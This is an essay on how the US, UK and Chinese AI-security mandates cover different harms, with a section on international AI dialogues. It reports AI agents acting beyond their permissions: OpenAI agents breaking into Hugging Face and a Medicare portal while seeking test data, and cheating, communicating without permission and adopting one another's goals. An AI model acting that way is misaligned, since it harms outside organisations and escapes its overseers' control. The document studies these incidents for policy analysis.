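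Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and brought in outside specialists. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on their own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July. Updates to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026) named the company's outside investigators: CrowdStrike, a security company, and METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out most of the earlier warning signs OpenAI had missed, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

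The Australian break-in happened first, on 19 June, but took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

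OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, through an address meant for tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month, he called it "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

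Albanese's department then ran a rapid review with the country's cyber intelligence agency, its AI Safety Institute and others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government published the review's 18 recommendations in November but not its findings. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The public therefore relies heavily on OpenAI's claim that the agent took little.

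### How far each text reaches

The table uses Lutnick's 2025 Commerce Department statement, Kyle's 2025 statement to the UK Parliament, and the Framework, mainly version 2.0. "Covered" means the text mentions the harm or its cause and nothing else in the text clearly rules the case out. "Arguable" means the answer depends on how broadly one reads a phrase. "Absent" means the text excludes the harm or has no words that reasonably fit it.

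These ratings are an interpretation made for this comparison, not any government's position. Officials in all three countries could dispute some of them.

| Harm | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, all victims abroad | Arguable: "biosecurity", but as a risk "to national security" | Covered: "chemical and biological weapons", with no limit on who the victims are | Covered: "peace and security risks across all regions" |
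| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Arguable: "cybersecurity", with no attacker specified, but only "capabilities" | Covered: risks "from the models themselves" | Covered: people "retain the final decision-making authority" |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | Arguable: same words, but a foreign victim and little damage | Arguable: same words, but only "serious AI risks" | Covered: same principle, and the risk grades start at low |
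| Discrimination | Absent: no mention | Absent: work "doesn't centre on" it | Covered: measures to prevent discrimination |
| Mass job loss | Absent: no mention | Absent: no mention | Covered: "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" |
| Gradual loss of human influence over institutions | Absent: no mention | Arguable: "the checks and balances of people directing them" | Arguable: loss of "independent learning, research, and creative capacity" |
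| A government's own surveillance, propaganda or war | Absent: only "malign foreign influence" | Absent: no mention | Arguable: manipulation aimed at "other countries", whoever does it |

A risk can be rated "covered" even if no one tests for it. The Framework gets the most "covered" ratings partly because it lists risks, which takes much less work than measuring them.

### An attack with no victims at home

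Most biological threats to people abroad also threaten people at home. A model that could help someone poison the milk supply in Lima could also help someone do so in Chicago, so a CAISI test of that ability would protect Peruvians too.

Cassava is a harder case because this root crop feeds hundreds of millions of people in Africa, but Americans grow and eat very little of it. Suppose a terrorist used a model to spread a cassava disease, and the resulting famine killed 200,000 people, none of them American or British. A CAISI evaluator who wanted to test models for this ability would have to explain how the disease threatened the United States.

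Lutnick listed biosecurity as an example of what to look for in tests of "risks to national security", so it probably counts only where it affects American national security, though the evaluator could point out that he didn't say whose biosecurity he meant. The evaluator could also argue that famine would bring down friendly governments. That might persuade a manager, but the 200,000 deaths would then matter only for their effect on American interests.

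Kyle described the British institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications" and did not say whose security. His statement mentions harm to "British citizens" only when discussing the criminal misuse team. The British text therefore gets a slightly better rating. However, Kyle also called Britain's national security a driving principle, and a short-staffed manager could cite that to turn down the cassava project.

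The Chinese wording, "across all regions", settles the question in principle, but a body such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory would still have to decide to run the test.

### Ability and tendency

CAISI's mandate clearly allows it to test whether a model has the skills that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face, because Lutnick named cybersecurity without requiring that a hostile state or a criminal be involved.

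But he asked CAISI to evaluate "capabilities", and the attack also depended on how the agents tended to behave. A capability test shows whether a model can break into a machine when told to, but not whether it would break into another company's machine unasked because the answers might be there. OpenAI's investigation found that the agents cheated, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. An evaluator who measured only capabilities could miss all four behaviors. Executive Order 14409 has the same limit, since its classified benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities".

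The only behavior Lutnick asked CAISI to test for is "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. If the agents had been built on a DeepSeek model, CAISI would have had a fairly clear instruction to study how they behaved, but the instruction does not apply to OpenAI because it is American. The word "malicious" might not fit either. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

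One could reasonably rate the American text more generously. In his introduction, Lutnick wanted the department to identify "threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". A model that attacks companies without being asked to is such a threat, wherever its developer is based. The center's later guide to handling incidents in training and evaluation suggests that its staff agree. But Lutnick's sentence comes before the six tasks and contains no instruction to run a test.

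The British text is clearer. Kyle wrote that risks might come from models as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute should scrutinize models "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin". The Framework's principle of human control also applies, because no person decided that the agents should attack Hugging Face.

It is less certain that this was loss of control in the full sense. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and began stopping the test runs that day, so people could stop the agents once they knew. By then the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for eight days, and nobody could fully undo the publication of private data. This uncertainty doesn't affect the British and Chinese ratings, because neither text requires control to be lost permanently.

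A more practical problem for all three governments is that their testers may never see the model that behaves this way, even if the mandate fully covers the behavior. The research model had no release date. The 30-day review in the American order comes just before a model goes to "trusted partners", and this model was never meant for them, so the developer would have to volunteer it. UK AISI also depends on what companies choose to share, and a Chinese company files a service only when it plans to offer it to the public.

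### A small breach in an allied country

The Medicare breach involved the same kind of behavior as the attack on Hugging Face, but it did less damage and its victim was a foreign government. Albanese later described the breach as minor, according to Head Topics.

These differences considerably weaken the case under the US mandate. Reading an ally's health statistics does not threaten US national security in any ordinary sense. An evaluator could still argue that an agent able to enter an Australian portal could enter an American one, so the rating is "arguable" rather than "absent".

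CAISI's mandate gave it a clearer role in opposing the Australian law that followed the break-in than in studying the break-in itself. Albanese's government announced that the law would require frontier developers to disclose incidents and allow independent tests of their models, and that a new regulator would enforce it. Lutnick told CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

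CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. Their support makes it hard to call such a rule burdensome.

In Britain the rating depends on the word "serious". On a strict reading, the breach doesn't qualify because the agent took no patient records. A broader reading would consider what the breach revealed: an agent with a routine research task had hacked a government website, and its developer didn't notice for almost two months. The broader reading seems more sensible for a body whose job is to warn ministers early, but Kyle did not say whether to judge seriousness by the damage done or by what might follow. This difficulty doesn't arise under the Framework, because a regulator can give a risk a low grade without ignoring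 it.

### Other bodies that deal with rogue agents

Other parts of the US government have taken up some of what CAISI's text leaves unclear. The Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reporting. MeriTalk reports that the force's chair, Jay Clayton, cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The administration told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems. Reporting and patching deal with incidents after they happen, whereas a tester might have found the agents' tendency beforehand.

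Prosecutors are less likely to fill the gap. Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access" a computer. That description suits a criminal who uses an agent to break into a bank's computers, but it fits OpenAI badly. Federal hacking law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the company says "no human directed" its agents' actions.

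Australian officials' plans address this kind of harm more directly. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", a phrase that doesn't mention a hostile actor. It also asked officials to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent such behavior. The proposed law is due in parliament in 2027, and if it passes, the regulator's powers will apply to any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. American, British and Chinese users might benefit from the disclosures, though the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the purpose was "to protect Australians".

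### Discrimination and the word "centre"

Kyle's statement to Parliament was slightly less restrictive on bias than his press release. He said the team's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which doesn't rule out doing some of it. The wording also doesn't exclude measurement, so UK AISI could report that a model rejects 30 of every 100 applicants with English surnames and 42 of every 100 with Nigerian ones, and leave others to decide whether the difference counts as discrimination.

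This reading is possible but strained, and a director who started such a project would still have to defend it against the press release.

In the United States, discrimination falls outside a mandate about national security. Other public bodies in the US and UK deal with some of it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law against discrimination in hiring, and Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces similar rules. Both mainly act after an employer has used a system and somebody has complained. But a rejected applicant rarely knows that a model was involved, let alone how it treated other applicants.

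China is the exception, because the standard behind its filing system calls for test questions on discrimination. Discrimination is the only harm in the table that a Chinese company has to test for before launching a chatbot.

### Jobs and influence

Of the three texts, only the Framework mentions job loss. In his statement, Lutnick used the phrase "U.S. economic and national security" to describe what AI would improve, and none of his six tasks mentions jobs. An American official could still argue that mass unemployment would damage that security.

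UK AISI already measures the length of software tasks that models can complete alone. If it did the same for bookkeeping and insurance claims, the results could give a labor ministry a year or two of warning before job losses, which official statistics count only after they happen. None of the three mandates, including China's, requires such tests, and Sheehan and Singer find that labor has played only a supporting role in China's binding AI rules.

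Gradual loss of human influence is harder to recognize, because it can happen without any model misbehaving. In a city planning office, for example, an AI system might draft every decision for an officer to approve. At first the officer reviews 20 a day and rejects three or four. Five years later the officer reviews 240 a day, with two minutes for each, and rejects almost none. The staff who knew how to assess an application have left. The officer can still reject a draft, but the system now in effect sets the city's planning policy.

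The Framework's principle of human control would not catch this, because people in that office "retain the final decision-making authority", as intended. The Framework also warns that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn, do research and create. That describes the loss of skill fairly well, though it concerns individuals more than institutions.

Kyle was explaining how models themselves might become dangerous, whereas this model does exactly what the city asked. His statement could be similarly stretched to cover the case, because he wrote of risks that arise without "the checks and balances of people directing them", and the planning office has lost its checks. UK AISI studies whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and how well society copes with AI, and its directors could choose to include such a case in that work.

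### When the government is the user

Suppose an interior ministry gives a frontier model access to millions of private messages and asks it to list the people most likely to organize a protest. The model follows its instructions, so there is no loss of control. Nobody has broken into the system, and the ministry may have the legal power to do this.

None of the three mandates clearly directs evaluators to examine this use. Lutnick treated political influence as a threat when it was foreign. The order's instruction to prosecute "anyone" who uses AI for illegal access could in principle apply to an official who acted without authority, but the main hacking statute on its list exempts lawfully authorized police and intelligence work.

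A British evaluator might cite Kyle's promise to "defend our democratic way of life", since a list of likely protesters would endanger that way of life. But Kyle wrote in the same passage that the government was responsible for that defense, and he did not consider that the government might be the source of the danger.

The Framework gets a slightly better rating because its passage on interference in other countries, read literally, covers China's own propaganda abroad. The passage doesn't cover domestic surveillance, which the Framework's concern for ideological security could easily be used to justify.

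Military use is also absent from the American and British mandates. Evaluators in both countries test whether models could help an enemy make weapons, but they have no instruction to test whether their own armed forces' models choose the wrong targets. Trump's separate memorandum asks for controllable systems in national security agencies, but those agencies would judge the systems they use.

Other bodies oversee surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies, including the Investigatory Powers Commissioner in Britain and courts, inspectors general and congressional committees in the United States. These bodies mostly ask whether surveillance is lawful and have less expertise in how a model singles out a person. China has no comparable body independent of the Communist Party.

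A testing body inside the government would struggle to do this job even with a mandate, because CAISI and UK AISI staff would be publishing findings about the agencies that fund them or supply them with secret data. The work should still be done, but it may be better to give it to someone else.

### Excluded, unmentioned or untested

A harm can be missing from a government's work because officials ruled it out, never mentioned it, or named it without anyone testing for it. It takes ministers to reverse an exclusion, but a director can often add an unmentioned harm by interpreting the mandate broadly. Testing for a harm that officials have already named mainly requires money, staff and someone assigned to measure it.

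Britain's is the only one of the three mandates that explicitly excludes some harms, namely those involving bias and freedom of speech. This makes its position on discrimination easier to criticize than the American one, though the practical result is much the same. Kyle also told Parliament who would handle bias instead, while Lutnick did not say who would in the United States.

The American text omits the most harms. Lutnick did not mention discrimination, jobs or gradual loss of influence, nor did he mention fraud or child sexual abuse, both of which Kyle named. Police and prosecutors handle these crimes, but they do not test models before release. Lutnick's statement is also the only one of the three that does not clearly cover a domestic model that causes harm on its own. Kyle left out jobs, psychological harm and the state's own use of AI, but UK AISI studies how models influence people,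 so at least some of the harms he omitted are tested.

Most of China's gaps are harms that the Framework names but no rule requires developers to test for, including weapons knowledge, loss of control and falling demand for labor. Chinese laboratories test for the first two voluntarily, but a company can ignore the results.

American and British testers also have a few similar gaps. Lutnick named backdoors, but NIST's key findings on DeepSeek did not mention them. Kyle named fraud and child sexual abuse, but neither was among the five subjects in UK AISI's first broad account of its results. Both bodies may have done this work privately. Publishing a backdoor test could reveal intelligence methods, and the criminal misuse team has obvious reasons not to publish its findings.

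Neither gradual loss of influence nor a government's own use of AI is rated "covered" in any column. The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap in all three texts. When the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own computers. CAISI's assessment that same month had counted the model's compliance with requests to write attacks as a weakness.

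That assessment was fair, since a criminal could use the same willingness. But a refusal can also do harm, and no mandate calls for evaluators to measure how often safeguards turn away a hospital or a company under attack. The American order comes closest to a remedy by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help local authorities, rural hospitals and utilities get advanced security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Chinese standard limits wrongful refusals to 5%, but its test questions cover subjects such as history and politics, not network defense.

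## Does a national-security framing protect humanity at large?

The American and British mandates leave out many harms because ministers limited the work to security. Defenders of that limit argue that governments act quickly on threats to the nation but slowly, if at all, on threats to everyone, so a national mandate may be the best protection people abroad will get. Critics answer that a state focused on its own security will keep evidence secret, race its rivals and ignore its own part in the danger. International relations scholars have had much the same argument about nuclear weapons and climate change.

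### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their view, an issue becomes a security matter when a leader presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience, such as a parliament, accepts this. The leader can then justify measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy or emergency powers. An issue can be dangerous without becoming a security matter. Road crashes, for example, kill more than a million people a year, but governments deal with them through speed limits and driving tests.

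Peter Kyle's speech in Munich met this test only in part. He described a threat to British citizens and their allies but asked for no exceptional powers. The Trump administration went further in 2026, when it classified its cyber benchmark and used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models.

Buzan and his colleagues were wary of such measures and generally preferred to handle problems through ordinary politics, because leaders who declare an emergency can escape questions from courts, legislators and critics. They also observed that people rally more readily around a state or a nation than around humanity, because rivalry with other countries strengthens loyalty to one's own and humanity as a whole has no rival.

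### When the threat is to everyone

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver used the term macrosecuritization for attempts to frame an issue as a security threat on a scale larger than one state. Cold War leaders rallied blocs of countries against communism or capitalism. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change appealed to all of humanity, as AI researchers do when they warn of human extinction.

Appeals on behalf of humanity have a poor record. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) presents the atomic bomb as a warning that states can adopt a technology that could destroy them and then be unable to give it up.

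The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain these failures. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy built around humanity's survival, for human-made dangers that could cause civilizational collapse or worse. His later doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, asked why states don't adopt such a policy. No world body has the authority to speak for humanity's security or the means to provide it, so the outcome depends on the great powers, and above all on whether they agree or compete.

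The early history of the bomb fits his account. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and both went on to build huge arsenals. Rivals can sometimes agree, as they did on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but that treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large biological weapons program.

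If Sears was right, the wording of a mandate matters less than relations between Washington and Beijing. A laboratory whose government fears losing to a rival would not slow down just because TC260 wrote that AI must benefit humanity or a British minister promised to protect allies.

In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) writes about nuclear weapons that national security and humanity's survival are often intertwined, because a state that neglects humanity's survival also puts its own at risk. This gives even a selfish government a reason to prevent a global catastrophe. Lewis-Jones adds that officials often lose sight of that reason because the strategic habits of rival great powers have so heavily shaped national-security thinking.

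### Money, secrets and access

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a larger American center shows what its supporters hope to gain from security status. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could put warnings in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary the president receives each morning. Staff would work on a computing cluster able to withstand attacks by foreign states, where they could examine a model's weights and run tests that use secret data on nuclear weapons design. The cluster would need only a few hundred advanced chips.

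The proposal also listed loss of human control among the dangers and justified all of this on grounds of American security. If the center used those means to discover that a model was sabotaging its overseers, people in every country where the model ran could benefit.

Funding has not so far tracked the national-security framing. CAISI has had a national-security mandate since June 2025, yet Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Britain also made its first large funding commitment before ministers put "security" in the institute's name. A defender of the framing could reply that an American center with "safety" in its name might have received nothing under Trump, which is plausible but impossible to check.

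The claim about classified expertise is stronger. CAISI can test models with the NSA and the nuclear laboratories, which few universities or charities could arrange. But that cooperation began under Biden, when the institute's remit was still broad, so a government can apparently bring in weapons experts without narrowing the institute's remit.

Access to unreleased models doesn't depend on a security mandate either. The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI while "safety" was still in its name. Putting national reviews first has also reduced access, since the White House's request in September 2026 kept new models from UK AISI, the more productive of the two teams by the developers' accounts.

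### Surviving a new government

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the renaming of the US institute in 2025 partly because it preserved the institute. He attributed the institute's survival to support from both parties, industry and the public, and thought its new tasks showed an understanding that "innovation and security must go hand in hand", as MacKenzie reported. Trump had repealed the order that created the institute and could have closed it. The security mandate probably made the institute easier to keep, although nobody in the administration seems to have said so.

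British experience suggests that an institute doesn't always need a security label to survive a change of government. The AI Safety Institute continued under that name for seven months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024.

Surviving also did little to make CAISI independent. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started leading the center. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Two months later officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments. Neither decision followed a change of government. As AI came to look more like a security matter, senior officials wanted more control over the testing, and CAISI, a small civilian agency, was badly placed to resist them.

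### Protection that crosses borders

Most fixes to a closed model also protect people in other countries, because the developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If British testers find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the developer blocks it, people in Nairobi and Jakarta become a little safer along with Londoners. This shared protection is the best-supported part of the case for a national framing, at least for misuse that begins with a commercial model.

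A national-security framing protects humanity at large less well when governments protect people by means other than the model itself. Early access under the American order may leave out foreign hospitals, and export controls on a hacking model keep it from defenders abroad as well as criminals. China's draft export ban, by contrast, could protect foreign networks better than domestic ones.

A harm that falls almost entirely on other countries, such as a famine caused by a cassava disease, is even harder to address under a national-security framing. No AI-assisted attack of that kind has happened, so the broad claim that preventing a catastrophe at home usually prevents it abroad is untested.

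### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot correct or use a test result they never see. A developer in Brazil could use CAISI's hijacking results to choose a safer model only because the center published them. A secret test can still lead a developer to fix a model, and there are good reasons to withhold the details of some attacks.

Secrecy also makes it harder to answer Khlaaf's concern that scrutiny in the name of security would be superficial. UK AISI has published results, but the NSA has given the public no way to judge its cyber benchmark.

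### Whose models get the attention

Critics also say that a national-security mandate draws attention to foreign adversaries and human attackers and away from the country's own models. CAISI's published work supports this, since its most detailed reports after June 2025 were about Chinese models and used American models mainly for comparison.

The center's private work may look quite different, since it has also tested unreleased American models. It could have found serious faults in them and told only the developers. The public record may therefore be a poor guide to how the center's staff spent their time.

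The British case suggests that a national-security mandate can cover a country's own misbehaving models if it is written to include them. UK AISI has kept working on loss of control since it became a security institute. Kyle's statements of its mandate allowed this because they mentioned risks from the models themselves. Lutnick did not clearly include such risks in the US mandate.

### Rivalry and speed

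Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman applied the worry about rivalry to AI in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), arguing that the belief that makes a race attractive also makes it very dangerous. If a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, it has a reason to race. But its rival can reason the same way and may attack before losing. Racing also leaves each side less time to check whether it can control what it is building.

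The US AI Action Plan of 2025 aimed at "global dominance" in AI. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of the technology, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The reply to Katzke and Futerman is that slowing down could also be dangerous if a more careless country takes the lead. The American and Chinese governments can each say this about the other, so the reply does little to end the race.

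Yet national-security concerns have also slowed some releases. Washington delayed GPT-5.6, and Chinese companies weakened or withheld models after the Commerce Ministry proposed its export ban. Both governments were dealing with offensive hacking, and officials can easily imagine a hacking tool being used against their own networks.

A harder case would be a model that gave its country a military advantage but sometimes disobeyed its operators. An official focused on the rival country might deploy it, while one focused on controlling the model might hold it back. Neither government has publicly faced that choice, so it is still uncertain how strongly rivalry would push them to deploy quickly.

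### The state as a source of harm

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked whether Sears's framework would safeguard humanity or globalize power. The question is fair because someone has to act in humanity's name, and in practice that means powerful states. A government that claimed to be saving humanity could justify surveillance or secrecy on a scale that national security alone might not.

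Critics of national-security framings are right that the mandates overlook governments' own use of AI, but a humanity-wide framing wouldn't necessarily fix this. TC260 writes about humanity's interests in the same document in which it defends ideological security.

Military AI is one area where the two leading powers have begun to discuss their own conduct. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

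This would be a large step if both armies followed it, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding is not in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An officer who approves a machine's list of 80 targets in four minutes is involved in the decision, at least in name. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations.

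### Joint tests and a renamed network

The British and American institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, and they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together before release in late 2024. In July 2026, after both had new names and narrower mandates, they jointly assessed Kimi K3. Two governments that each put their own citizens first could still share the work, because a simulated network attack is the same test in either country.

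The September interruption showed how much this depends on Washington's goodwill. Both teams could study Kimi K3 without anyone's permission, but the White House can ask American companies to withhold their newest models.

A wider group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. In a 2025 exercise, they tested models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, so such tests matter to people whom an English-speaking evaluator could easily overlook.

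In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" without replacing it with "security". The choice was probably convenient, since governments that disagree about whom to protect can still agree on how many times to repeat a test or how to score an answer. But sharing a method doesn't oblige them to share results. An American agency could use the network's method in a classified test without telling the other members anything.

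### A dialogue with two names

China and the United States had tried to talk about AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Official talks then stopped for two years.

Unofficial meetings continued in November 2025, when more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai to discuss how to sort AI risks into levels, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), an announcement from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University. They worked through specific scenarios, partly to understand what each side meant by "loss of control".

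At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Bessent called the planned talks one of the meeting's three most important achievements. By then the two governments shared at least one fear, that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

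Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first round in the United States in September, during trade negotiations. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. Both sides sent senior economic officials, which avoided the Geneva mismatch. But AI safety was now being discussed alongside tariffs and chips, so a dispute over one subject could easily hold up another.

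Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue as being about artificial intelligence. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans also said the leaders had agreed to use this wording, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI".

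The names matter little by themselves. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found that the two governments described the outcome in similar terms, and Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for all AI. A disagreement over what counts as an "incident" would do much more damage. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer the hotline at each end.

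Chinese participants had the same concern. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says China and the US must first decide what counts as a "major risk" and which model behavior is a serious loss of control. Only then could they settle which incidents to report, how soon, and what happens if one side fails to report them.

The US and Chinese governments might agree on a short list, since both worry about attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and agents that escape control. These are also among the AI harms most likely to kill people in large numbers. A longer list would be harder to agree on. The US government would be unlikely to accept a chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party as an incident, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept CAISI's list of misleading Chinese narratives. If the dialogue works, two national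 framings could protect people everywhere from some catastrophes while leaving discrimination and job losses off the agenda.

The talks have survived some friction. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the summit Trump said the technology needed watching but rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to AFP that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he believed America was ahead. If so, his support might weaken as Chinese models catch up.

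The next round of the official dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said that officials would compare ways of testing models before release and set up a direct line for serious incidents. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the round for 27 November. By early December neither government seemed to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether the officials met that day or what they agreed.

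The summer's break-ins show why the hotline could matter. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network while looking for test answers, Beijing might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. A call from Washington could help if American officials already knew about the break-in, but OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia.
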